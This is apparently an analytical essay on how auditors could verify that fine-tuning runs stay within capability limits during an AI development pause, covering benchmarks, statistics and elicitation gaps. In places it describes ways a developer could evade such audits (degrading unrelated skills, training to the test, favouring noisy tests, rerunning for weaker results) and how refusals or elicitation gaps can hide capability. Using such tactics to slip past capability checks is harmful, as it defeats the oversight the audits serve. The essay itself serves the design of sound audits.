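The model's score on finding vulnerabilities has doubled, but the total has fallen by one point, so the run passes under the rule described earlier. This can happen by accident, because training on a narrow subject often weakens other skills. A developer could also cause it deliberately by adding training data that makes the model worse at, say, history.

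An index based on item response theory weights its benchmarks differently from a simple average but has the same weakness. Epoch acknowledges that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI score despite being very capable in its own field. Epoch also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, on the same scale as the general index. For example, a model can score 160 in mathematics and 155 on the general index.

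*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on how unevenly fine-tuning changes a model. The team fine-tuned four open models, with between 1 and 8 billion weights, on five harmless datasets. Four had answers that a program could check, and covered school mathematics, school science, harder science with worked reasoning, and yes-or-no reading questions. The fifth was a general set of instructions. The team trained each model on each dataset with four settings of LoRA, a method that saves compute by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. This made 80 runs, each with five passes through the data. After each pass, they measured the model's accuracy on the four checkable tasks, the coherence of its writing, and its responses to 1,840 requests for harmful help.

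Accuracy on the training task rose for nearly every model and dataset, but safety did not consistently improve or worsen. Harmful answers generally became more common during the first two passes and then less common. By the last pass, the smallest model gave more harmful answers than before fine-tuning, the two largest gave about as many, and the fourth gave fewer. An auditor who tested a checkpoint after the second pass could have reached a different conclusion from one who tested the final model.

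The choice of judge also mattered. One automated judge rated whether an answer was harmful, and another rated whether the model had complied with the request. The two measures did not agree on models trained with the general instructions. Some models trained on the school-science and yes-or-no datasets answered even the safety questions with a single letter or word, and the first judge marked many of these meaningless replies from one such model as unsafe. Vishnubhotla and colleagues conclude that these ratings reflected a lack of capability rather than a lack of safety.

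The study used models far smaller than frontier models and did not test for dangerous skills, so it can't show how often a frontier training run would improve such a skill unnoticed. But it is good evidence against testing a fine-tuned model with only one benchmark and one judge. A model that has learned to reply in single letters might also fail a long cybersecurity task that it still has the skills to do.

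It would be safer to set one limit for general ability and a separate one for each dangerous field, and to fail a run that exceeds any of them. The AI Futures Project similarly suggests an index like ECI that might focus on risky abilities, such as automating AI research. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), Anthropic also plans to track general capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research. However, every added test is another chance for a harmless run to fail by luck. Separate limits would also block some safety improvements. A developer might have to teach a model more about software attacks before it could reliably recognise and refuse requests for them, and that added knowledge could put the model over the cyber limit.

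### Saturated tests and leaked questions

A test is saturated when the best models answer almost everything correctly, leaving little room for a higher score. If the baseline scored 98% on the auditor's test, no run could exceed a 3-point limit on improvement, however much more capable it made the model. A test can also be so hard that two models with very different abilities both score close to zero.

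Under the ECI formula, the same rise in percentage points represents a larger gain in capability as scores approach 100%. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, a rise from 62% to 65% corresponds to 1.3 index points, or about five weeks of progress at Epoch's rate of 14 points a year. A rise from 95% to 98% corresponds to 9.5 index points, or about eight months. A limit set in percentage points therefore becomes looser as the model improves, while a limit set in index points allows the same gain at any score.

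Even an index needs some benchmarks that are hard enough for the models it measures. Benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a benchmark on reproducing research results that went from about 20% success in 2024 to saturation fifteen months later. Mythos Preview saturated all of Anthropic's automated tests of AI research, and most of the benchmarks in the company's index were too easy for it, which made its index score less certain.

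The time horizon has the same problem. METR estimated that Mythos Preview could complete tasks of at least 16 hours, near the top of what its existing tasks could measure. In June, METR (2026) tested the later Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and still could not put an upper bound on the model's ability. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) ran only a few tests itself and relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview.

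METR (2026) then judged Mythos 5.2 to be "a substantial step above" an earlier Claude model on tasks with checkable answers. It based this mostly on one test of AI research and on what Anthropic had told it. Experts can notice a large advance when tests can no longer measure it, but their judgement is hard to compare with a numerical gain limit. In a pause audit, the developer would also supply much of the evidence about its own compliance.

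Leaked questions cause the opposite error, a false gain. If the medical records contained the answers to 35 questions that the baseline got wrong, the model's score could rise by 7 points and the run would fail. A leak before the baseline test can hide a real gain. If the baseline has memorised 100 answers, it already gets those questions right, so a fifth of the test can't show an improvement.

Developers can check for memorised answers. *Section 6*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview, describes such checks on SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs for models to fix. Anthropic filtered out problems the model might have memorised, using stricter and looser definitions, and the results held up each time. It left out another benchmark, MMMU-Pro, because it could not resolve its doubts about leaks. An auditor could apply the same filter to both versions of a model,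 but the filter would not catch a developer that had trained on questions of the same type without copying any. Epoch warns that the index can overestimate some models because developers can optimise for particular benchmarks.

Private questions protect against both copying and training to the test. But a developer that runs the model on its own computers for the auditor can record every prompt, so the auditor must either control the computers or use the questions for only one audit. Secrecy also makes appeals harder, since the developer can't point out a faulty question it has never seen.

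Fresh questions make a leak matter less, and they suit this audit because auditors can test both the saved baseline and the fine-tuned model on them. Scores from different audits are then not directly comparable unless some questions or models overlap, as they do in ECI. Someone also has to write and check each new set of questions.

Harder tasks are the only real remedy for saturation, but they are probably also the most expensive option. Timing one expert on each of 50 tasks that take 16 hours would require 800 hours of skilled work, not counting the time needed to design the tasks and check that they can be graded reliably. If models keep improving outside the pause, or if most tests are already saturated when the pause starts, the auditor will need these tasks from the first day. If the pause held, the tasks would at least go out of date more slowly.

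### Three places to set the limit

The audit described so far limits the change from the developer's own baseline. The rules could instead set an absolute ceiling, or a ceiling at the level of the best existing model from any developer. The same run can pass under one of these limits and fail under another.

On Anthropic's index, as reported by oaoage, Claude 3.6 Sonnet scores 133, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 140, and o1, which was already on the market when 3.7 came out, 142.5. Suppose Anthropic had declared 3.7 as a fine-tuning run starting from 3.6, during a pause with either a gain limit of 3 points or an absolute ceiling of 145. The table also includes o3 as a hypothetical run starting from o1, and an invented security repair that raises o1's score by one point. It takes o1 as the best existing model and ignores error margins.

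| Run | Scores | Limit of 3 points above own baseline | Ceiling at best existing model (142.5) | Absolute ceiling (145) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.6 to 3.7 Sonnet | 133 to 140 | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Repair of o1 (invented) | 142.5 to 143.5 | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| o1 to o3 | 142.5 to 149 | Fail | Fail | Fail |

A limit based on the developer's own baseline would have stopped Claude 3.7 Sonnet, even though a stronger model already existed. That seems excessive if the only aim is to keep the frontier from advancing. But letting weaker developers catch up increases the number of companies whose weights are worth stealing, and the leading company may refuse to join a pause that removes its lead.

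Many errors cancel out when a model is measured against its developer's own baseline. If the auditor's prompts suit a model badly, they will probably lower its scores before and after fine-tuning by a similar amount. Comparisons between companies don't have this advantage. For example, Anthropic gave its own models a better set-up than OpenAI's, so o1's score of 142.5 may understate what it could do. The advantage lasts only while the baseline is trustworthy. If each approved model becomes the next baseline, the permitted gains can accumulate.

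A ceiling set at the level of the best existing model most closely matches the stated purpose of a pause. Anthropic already makes this kind of comparison, though only with its own models. In its May 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic (2026) concluded that the model "does not advance the capability frontier" beyond Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time. To apply the rule to the whole industry, an auditor would need to know how capable every company's best model is, including models used only in-house. The rules should also fix the ceiling on the day the pause begins, because otherwise one company that broke the pause would raise the ceiling for all the others. The company that owns the best model would have no room for any gain, so even a harmless repair could fail the test unless the rules added a small tolerance.

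Absolute ceilings make the most sense where a particular level of ability is dangerous in itself. Anthropic has two such thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, one for help with known weapons and a higher one for help with new ones. It treats Opus 5.5 as having reached the first but not the second. The AI Futures Project suggests an ECI ceiling for models that companies use in AI research, as a more complicated alternative to requiring that such models be at least nine months old. An absolute ceiling allows any gain below it, which is reasonable for a weak model but risky for one that could reach the ceiling in a single run. For general ability, nobody knows at which index score serious danger begins, so any number would be partly a political choice.

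A pause could combine all three limits. For general ability, weaker developers could improve up to a ceiling fixed at the level of the best model on the first day, and the strongest developer would have a small allowance above its own baseline for repairs. Absolute ceilings would apply in biology, cybersecurity and AI research, whatever a model's general score. On Epoch's scale, an allowance of 3 points would give the strongest developer about eleven weeks of ordinary progress, which seems too generous for a pause meant to last six months. An allowance of 1 point would be easier to defend, if the tests could reliably detect so small a gain.

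## How small a gain the tests can detect

In the medical-coding example, the fine-tuned model answered 319 of 500 questions correctly and the baseline answered 310. Nine extra correct answers could easily be luck. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for comparing test results, warns that scores from two tests of the same model can differ by more than the published scores of two separate models do.

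The statistical methods for separating luck from ability are old. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explains how to apply them to language models by treating a test's questions as a random sample from a much larger pool that the tester could have used. The aim is to estimate the score a model would get on the whole pool. The standard error is the typical distance between that score and the measured one.

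### Where the noise comes from

A different 500 questions on the same subjects would give a somewhat different score, and this error is larger when the questions come in related groups. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. When Miller allowed for the grouping, the standard error was about three times as large as the formula for unrelated questions gives, so the test was about as precise as one with 1,000 unrelated questions. An auditor who wrote 500 questions, five about each of 100 documents, would have the same problem.

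Chance also affects scores because a model picks its words partly at random, so it may solve a problem on one attempt but not on the next. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured this in agent tasks, where a model works through many steps with software tools. They tested three models on the 500 software bugs of SWE-bench Verified, with two sets of agent software and two settings for randomness, and ran each combination ten times, for 60,000 attempts in all. Depending on the combination, the best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. In one pair of attempts at the same bug, the model wrote 93 identical tokens and then phrased its next step slightly differently. One attempt then searched a single file and failed, while the other searched the whole folder and succeeded. For office work, *SaaS-Bench* (2026) also reports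 very different scores from three attempts by Claude Sonnet 4.6 at handling the same employee grievance.

Testers can try to reduce noise by lowering a model's temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it picks each token. But Bjarnason and colleagues still found variation between runs at a temperature of zero, because of rounding and the way computers process many requests together. Lowering the temperature also changed what they were measuring, as one model solved 31.4% of the bugs at its usual temperature and 20.4% at zero. Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise.

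Graders also add errors, particularly when another AI model judges the answers. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Solomon Messing that typical testing software reports standard errors 40 to 60% too small. If that were true of an audit, a reported standard error of 2.2 points should have been between 3.7 and 5.5. A judge's mistakes do limited harm if they are the same for both versions of a model, but a preference for a certain style of writing is a bigger problem because fine-tuning often changes style.

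Faulty tasks can also hide a gain. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a widely used coding benchmark, are broken. If neither version of a model could pass those tasks, a true gain of 3 points on the sound ones would appear as 2.1 points on the whole test.

In agent tasks, the computing set-up can affect scores more than anything else. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, found that 63% of Claude Opus 4.8's successes on SWE-Bench Pro came from looking up the published fix instead of working it out. When Cursor restricted internet access and hid the software's revision history, Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. An auditor who changed those settings between the two tests could mistake the difference for a large change in ability. Leaving out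 even a few tasks can matter too. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems on o3 and o4-mini because of infrastructure problems. The 23 missing problems are 4.6% of the test, which is more than the gain limit in the medical-coding example. The auditor should therefore compare only tasks that ran properly for both versions.

Training is partly random. Developers usually start it from a random seed, a number that determines, for example, the order in which the model sees its data. Two runs that differ only in their seeds produce different models. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared such pairs and found more significant differences than chance would explain on one benchmark and fewer on another. In an audit, a gain from a lucky seed is a real gain, not measurement error, because the auditor judges the weights that the developer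 wants to use. Seeds matter more when a developer uses a small trial run to predict the main one, or repeats a failed run in the hope of a weaker result.

### Asking both versions the same questions

Many of the same questions are usually hard for both a fine-tuned model and its baseline. Giving both versions the same questions removes the risk that one gets an easier set, and lets the auditor compare their results question by question.

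Suppose a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong answer 0. The auditor subtracts the baseline's score from the fine-tuned model's on each question and averages the results to get the capability change. Its standard error is

SE = √[(s_A² + s_B² − 2 × r × s_A × s_B) / n],

where n is the number of questions, s_A and s_B are the standard deviations of the two versions' scores on single questions, and r is the correlation between those scores. At an accuracy of 50%, each standard deviation is 0.5. With 500 questions and a correlation of 0.5, the standard error is √(0.25/500), or about 2.2 percentage points. Giving each version different questions would make the correlation zero and raise the standard error to 3.2 points.

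With these figures, the two versions would get the same result on about 375 of the 500 questions, both right or both wrong, so only the other 125 can affect the difference between their scores. If the versions are equally able, each of those 125 is like a coin toss between them. The typical gap between heads and tails in 125 tosses is √125, or about 11, so the scores would typically differ by about 11 answers, which is 2.2% of 500.

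A correlation of 0.5 is a realistic assumption. Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, on many benchmarks, the variance of the difference between two models is about p(1 − p), where p is their accuracy. The formula gives this variance when the correlation is 0.5.

The minimum detectable gain is the smallest true gain that a test would detect 80% of the time, by the usual convention. The convention also sets the false-alarm rate at 5%, counting both false gains and false losses. The minimum detectable gain is then (1.96 + 0.84) × SE, or about 6.3 points with 500 questions, which is more than twice the 3-point limit in the medical-coding example.

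| Questions | Standard error (points) | Minimum detectable gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2.2 | 6.3 |
| 2,000 | 1.1 | 3.1 |
| 5,000 | 0.7 | 2.0 |
| 19,600 | 0.4 | 1.0 |

Detecting a gain half as large takes four times as many questions. Writing 19,600 good questions for one audit would be impractical, especially if the auditor wanted new ones each time.

### Asking each question several times

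Fortunately, much of the error comes from the randomness of the answers, which the auditor can reduce without writing anything new. Miller's formula for the minimum detectable gain separates the two kinds of noise:

minimum detectable gain = (1.96 + 0.84) × √[(ω² + σ_A²/K + σ_B²/K) / n].

Here ω² is the variance of the true gain across questions, σ_A² and σ_B² measure the randomness in each version's answers to a given question, and K is the number of times each version answers each question. Increasing K reduces the second and third terms but not the first. In Miller's example, with 198 questions, increasing K from 1 to 10 lowers the minimum detectable gain from 13.2 to 7.5 points.

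The benefit depends on the size of ω², which Wang's measurements suggest is often small. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, the standard error from the choice of questions was typically less than half the standard error from randomness in the answers. It was only about a sixth when Wang compared two training runs that started from the same checkpoint, which resembles the comparison in an audit. The table applies both ratios to the auditor's 500 questions.

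| Answers per question from each version | Minimum detectable gain if question noise is half of answer noise | If it is a sixth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.3 points | 6.3 points |
| 10 | 3.3 points | 2.2 points |
| 36 | 3.0 points | 1.5 points |
| No limit | 2.8 points | 1.0 point |

So ten answers per question give most of the benefit. The lower ratio is probably more realistic for a short fine-tuning run, which leaves most of the model's behaviour unchanged. A long reinforcement-learning run might improve performance on some kinds of question far more than on others, in which case more answers to the same questions would help less.

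Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a 1-point gain on SWE-bench Verified takes 36 runs of each version of the model, and a 2-point gain takes about nine. These figures account only for the randomness between runs on the benchmark's 500 bugs. They suit an auditor who cares about those particular bugs, but are somewhat optimistic for one who wants to measure the model's skill at software engineering in general.

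Repeated answers also help to explain a gain. One of their agents solved 34.4% of the bugs on an average attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and 15.5% in all five. Fine-tuning that only made this agent more consistent could raise its average score by many points without letting it solve any bug it couldn't solve before. That gain would still matter, since a reliable agent is more useful than an erratic one, but the auditor could use the repeated answers to tell it apart from a new skill.

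Running two versions of a model 36 times on each of 500 tasks takes 36,000 attempts, which may be too many if each takes an hour. The developer's caps on the number of requests may also prevent statistically significant results, as Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. For multiple-choice questions that the model answers without reasoning first, the auditor can instead read off the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. This removes the randomness of the answers, so one attempt per question is enough. It doesn't work for long reasoning or agent tasks, which matter most in a pause.

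### Two ways to apply a 3-point limit

An auditor needs a rule for turning a noisy result into a verdict. Two rules that sound alike give very different outcomes, even if both use a one-sided 5% test, which checks only whether the gain is too large.

Under the rule of "no significant gain", the run passes unless the data show that the model improved. With 500 questions and one answer to each, the run fails only if the measured gain exceeds 1.645 × 2.2, or about 3.7 points. An equivalence test, which follows the cautious rule described earlier, passes the run only if the data rule out a gain above the limit. The measured gain plus 3.7 points must be less than the 3-point limit, so the new model has to score more than 0.7 points below the old one. The medical-coding model, with a measured gain of 1.8 points, would pass under the first rule but not the equivalence test, because its true gain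 could be as high as 5.5 points.

The table shows how often each rule would pass a run, with one answer per question.

| True gain | No significant gain, 500 questions | No significant gain, 2,000 questions | Equivalence test, 500 questions | Equivalence test, 2,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 95% | 95% | 38% | 85% |
| 3 points | 62% | 15% | 5% | 5% |
| 6 points | 15% | Under 1% | Under 1% | Under 1% |

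If the auditor checks only whether a gain is statistically significant, everyone who relies on the pause bears the risk of an imprecise test. With 500 questions, this rule passes 62% of runs that gain 3 points and 15% of those that gain 6. A developer that wanted to evade the pause would prefer a short test with inconsistent grading, since a noisier test makes a real gain harder to prove. The rule also works badly with very precise tests, because it doesn't take the 3-point limit into account. With 20,000 questions, it would fail 88% of runs with a true gain of 1 point, which the pause allows.

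An equivalence test shifts the burden to the developer. With 500 questions, 62% of runs that changed nothing would not pass. Even with 2,000 questions, a permitted gain of 2.5 points would pass only about 12% of the time, so developers would have to plan runs whose gains stayed well below the limit. A developer can improve its chances by using more questions or collecting more answers to each one. About 3,000 questions would give an unchanged model a 95% chance of passing. Ten answers to each of the original 500 questions would give it a chance of between 81% and 98%, depending on which of Wang's two ratios applied.

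The equivalence test seems the better choice for a pause, because wrongly passing a run usually does more harm than delaying it. Security repairs may be an exception. With a reserve of questions prepared in advance, the auditor could quickly run a large test of a repair.

Regulators have long used equivalence tests to compare generic drugs with the originals, and researchers have begun to apply them to language models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* measures changes in a model's dispositions, not its capabilities, but its design would suit an audit. It compares answers question by question and fixes the equivalence limits in advance. It also includes a null test, which compares two samples of answers from the same model, so any difference is noise. An auditor could run this test on the baseline before every audit. If two samples from the baseline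 repeatedly differed by 5 points when the formula predicted about 2, the auditor would know that the grader or the computing set-up was adding errors that the formula didn't account for.

### Uncertainty in index points and task lengths

The same statistics apply to a limit of one point on the ECI, Epoch's combined index. Before it revised its method in November 2026, Epoch AI gave 90% intervals of 140.9 to 143.7 for o1 and 145.3 to 148.5 for o3. If the two errors were independent, the 4.4-point difference between the models would have a standard error of about 1.3 points. The minimum detectable gain would then be 3.6 points, or about three months of progress at the rate Epoch estimates, so an auditor could not enforce a one-point limit with intervals that wide.

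Álvarez and Barry (2026) say in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that the revised method gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty and allows direct comparison between models. It produces thousands of sets of plausible values, each covering every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty and slope. Within each set, an auditor could subtract the baseline's capability from the fine-tuned model's. An error that affected both versions equally, such as a wrong estimate of a benchmark's difficulty, would then largely cancel out.

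Errors in the scale as a whole also affect a comparison between two scores less than they affect a single score. Epoch AI treats the scores of the two models that anchor its scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, as exact, and each interval describes a model's position relative to them. The highest score so far is 174, for Claude Fable 5.2 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*), which is far above both anchors. An error of 10% in the estimated distance between the anchors would move that score by about 4 points but change a one-point gain by only a tenth of a point.

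However, the index overstates the uncertainty about the difference between two versions of one model, because it doesn't fully account for their similarity. Epoch's method lets each benchmark have its own amount of noise, with a starting assumption of around 10 percentage points for a model that scores about 50%. Much of that noise comes from some benchmarks happening to suit some models. A benchmark that suits the baseline will probably suit the fine-tuned version too, but the method treats the two versions' deviations from their expected scores as unrelated.

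An auditor could get a more precise answer by comparing the two versions question by question and using the index only to convert the limit into percentage points on the benchmark. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, one index point is worth about 2.5 percentage points near the middle of the scale. About 2,500 questions would then give an unchanged model an 80% chance of passing an equivalence test with a one-point limit. On a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21, one index point is worth about 5 percentage points, and about 560 questions would be enough. A one-point limit looks feasible, but the auditor would need several such benchmarks to distinguish general improvement from a gain on one kind of puzzle.

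Saturated benchmarks would make this approach unreliable. Epoch's method can't handle scores of exactly 0% or 100%, so it changes them to 0.1% and 99.9%. Tim H (2026) objects in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that this choice affects the results. This is probably because, in the index's formula, small differences in score near 100% correspond to large differences in capability. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, an expected score of 99.9% places a model 69 points above the benchmark's difficulty, while 99.99% places it 92 points above. The auditor should drop any benchmark on which either version of the model comes near a perfect score.

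Time horizon estimates are much less certain for frontier models. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. That interval spans more than three and a half doublings. If a doubling is worth about 5 index points, this is about 18 points, or more than a year of progress. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the test was nearly saturated and had few very long tasks, many of them with human times that were guessed, not measured. Most of METR's original tasks took people eight hours or less, according to its progress report (METR, 2026). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in the title of a November update, describe AI R&D-relevant model capabilities as "improving rapidly" and "getting harder to measure".

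The human times are also uncertain. METR's analysis treats the average time of the people who succeeded at a task as exact. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), allowing for uncertainty in those times widened the intervals by 14%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3, but the horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. That is encouraging for an audit, because the auditor would use the same human times for both versions of the model, so an error in them should affect the two horizons similarly.

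Equal proportional gains in time horizon do not always mean equal gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people two minutes were nearly as hard for the models as tasks that take thirty. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes therefore takes a much smaller gain in ability than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A limit written as a percentage increase in time horizon would be too strict for weak models with horizons between two and thirty minutes. The auditor would do better to compare how often the two versions complete each task, and report the time horizon only to explain the result to governments and the public.

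### False alarms over many audits

A pause that lasted several months would involve many audits. Suppose developers declare 40 harmless runs, and the auditor applies the "no significant gain" rule with a 5% false-alarm rate. On average, two of the runs would fail the audit, and the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^40, or about 87%. One failed audit would therefore be weak evidence that anyone had broken the pause, and governments would need to know this before accusing each other.

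Setting separate limits for general ability, biology, cybersecurity and AI research would cause more false alarms. With four independent tests, a harmless run would fail at least one about 19% of the time, so seven or eight of the 40 runs would fail. False alarms may also come in clusters. If the auditor measured the baseline only once and the score was 2 points too low, every later version's gain would look 2 points larger than it was. Retesting the baseline for each audit, preferably on fresh questions, reduces this risk.

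The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of tests. With 40 audits, each would use a rate of 0.125% instead of 5%, and the chance of any false alarm among the harmless runs would fall to about 5%. But with 500 questions, a run would fail only if its measured gain exceeded 6.8 points. The auditor would miss a true gain of 5 points 78% of the time, compared with 28% without the correction.

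A cheaper option is for the auditor to repeat the test on fresh questions whenever a run fails, and to uphold the failure only if the second test also finds a significant gain. The table compares these options.

| Procedure after a first test of 500 questions | Chance of any false alarm in 40 harmless runs | Chance of missing a true 5-point gain |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 87% | 28% |
| Bonferroni correction | 5% | 78% |
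| Retest on 500 fresh questions | 10% | 48% |
| Retest on 2,000 fresh questions | 10% | 28% |

The larger retest is the best of these. It removes most false alarms and adds almost no missed gains, because a true gain of 5 points would nearly always show up again with 2,000 questions. Only about two harmless runs in 40 would need it. The first test still misses 28% of true 5-point gains, but the auditor could reduce that to under 1% by asking each of the 500 questions ten times.

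With equivalence tests, the chance of at least one wrongful pass grows with the number of runs. If developers submitted 40 runs that each gained exactly 3 points, the chance that at least one would pass is also 87%. Larger gains are less likely to pass. With 500 questions, a run that gained 5 points would have about a 0.6% chance of passing, and 40 such runs would have about a 20% chance of at least one pass. Small gains spread over successive runs are a separate problem, because each pass could be correct.

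A Bonferroni correction would make wrongful passes less likely, but many more harmless runs would fail. Even with 2,000 questions, an unchanged model's chance of passing would drop from 85% to 37%. A larger test with the ordinary 5% rule protects better against large gains, because runs with such gains are very unlikely to pass and more harmless runs do pass.

Retests need more care here than under the other rule. If the auditor kept adding questions to an inconclusive result and stopped as soon as the run passed, the chance of wrongly passing it would rise with every look at the data. Medical researchers who check a drug trial before it ends face the same problem, so they decide in advance how many times to look and set a stricter standard for each look to keep the total chance of error at 5%. An auditor could plan one look after 2,000 questions and another after 4,000. The stricter standards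 would make a harmless run slightly less likely to pass at the first look, but most harmless runs would still not need the second set of questions.

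## When test scores understate what a model can do

Asking more questions makes a score more precise, but a model that misunderstands the instructions, refuses to answer or runs out of computing time will still score below its ability. Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability, and the elicitation gap is the difference between what the model can do and what a test gets it to do. *Frontier Lag* (2026), a study of how academic papers report AI capabilities, traces the idea to METR, the UK government's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models. Apollo observed that models often fail a task when given only the question but succeed with tools and a better set-up.

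A gap of constant size would do no harm in a before-and-after audit. Suppose a model's ability on some scale is A and its elicitation gap is G, so its score is A − G. Then

score after − score before = (A_after − A_before) − (G_after − G_before).

The measured change in capability is the true change minus any change in the gap between what the model can do and what its test scores show. A constant gap cancels out, but if fine-tuning changes the gap, the audit can miss a real gain or report one that didn't happen.

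| What happens to the gap | Ability | Gap | Score | True change | Measured change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It stays the same | 60 to 66 | 10 to 10 | 50 to 56 | 6 | 6 |
| It shrinks | 60 to 60 | 10 to 4 | 50 to 56 | 0 | 6 |
| It grows | 60 to 66 | 4 to 10 | 56 to 56 | 6 | 0 |

If the gap between what a model can do and what it scores shrinks by 6 points during fine-tuning, the model looks 6 points better even though its ability hasn't changed. This can happen when the model has only learned the grader's preferred answer format. A gap that grows by 6 points hides a real gain of the same size. The medical-coding run might widen the gap if it taught the model to reply with short codes and the model stopped working through problems step by step.

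Unlike random error, this error does not shrink as the auditor adds questions. The medical-coding model had a measured gain of 1.8 points, so if its gap had grown by 1.2 points, the true gain would have reached the 3-point limit. A careful equivalence test therefore must allow for both errors. With 2,000 questions and one answer to each, random error takes up about 1.8 of the 3 points, which leaves 1.2 points for the measured gain and any growth in the gap combined.

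Nobody can directly measure the gap between a model's test scores and its ability, because ability can only be inferred from scores. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026), a theoretical paper on the limits of evaluation, argues that behavioural tests can establish the least a model can do, but can establish the most only if the model cooperates. In practice, an auditor can define ability as the best score they can get from a model with a stated amount of effort, then put the same effort into testing the model before and after fine-tuning.

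### Equal effort on both versions

A prompt that suits one version of a model may not suit the other. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested a small open model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on 120 problems from AIME, an American school mathematics competition. Its score rose from 10.0% before reinforcement learning to 19.3% after. The trained model nearly always began its answers with "Alright", so the team made the original model begin with that word too. This raised the original model's score to 13.2% without any training, which cut the measured gain from 9.3 points to 6.1. The 3.2-point difference is larger than the 3-point limit in the medical-coding example.

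An auditor can reduce this problem by searching equally hard for a good set-up for each version. For example, it could try the same 20 prompts on both versions with a set of practice questions, then use each version's best prompt in the real test. The practice questions need to be separate from the real test questions because the best of 20 noisy scores is partly due to luck. If something helps one version, the auditor should also try it on the other.

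A model can also score below its ability if it gets too little computing time. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the original model's answers averaged 3,248 tokens and the trained model's averaged 6,504. A cap of 4,000 tokens would have cut off many of the trained model's answers and hidden part of its gain.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, UK AI Security Institute, 2026) measured how much frontier models gain from larger token budgets. Six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 took five tests with far more tokens than testers usually allow. The table gives the average gain over the usual budget, or over the top of the usual range where published tests use different budgets.

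| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

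The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because the team used only 12 of its problems, but the two oldest models stopped improving at smaller budgets, while later models generally kept improving. This matters for an audit because, if fine-tuning taught a model to make good use of long computing time, a test with a small budget might show no gain while one with a large budget might show a big gain. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing models at matched budgets over a wide range. An auditor following this advice would plot both versions' scores against tokens used and apply the gain limit at several points, including the largest budget a well-funded user could afford.

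Scores also depend on how many attempts the model gets and what it learns between them. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting the models submit further answers added 25.2 points if they were told whether each answer was correct, and 9.3 points if they weren't. Immediate feedback is realistic for writing attack code, which either works or doesn't, but usually not for designing a laboratory experiment. The test plan has to fix one rule on attempts and feedback for each kind of task and apply it to both versions of the model.

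### Refusals that look like inability

Refusals can distort the comparison more than prompts do, especially when the fine-tuning run is meant to change how often the model refuses. Suppose the baseline refuses 10% of the auditor's security questions and correctly answers 60% of the rest, for a score of 54%. After a security repair, the model refuses 40% and correctly answers 80% of the rest, for a score of 48%. The score has fallen by 6 points, although the model may have become much better at finding vulnerabilities. Dropping the refused questions doesn't solve the problem, because the model may have refused the hardest ones.

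*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes an extreme case. OpenAI tested gpt-oss, a model whose weights it was about to publish, on written questions about creating biological threats. The version it planned to release scored 0.0 because it refused to answer. After further training that removed the refusals and improved its biology and web browsing, the model scored above the human expert baseline of about 20%. An auditor comparing those two scores would have seen a gain of more than 20 points, but could not have told how much was new skill and how much was willingness to answer.

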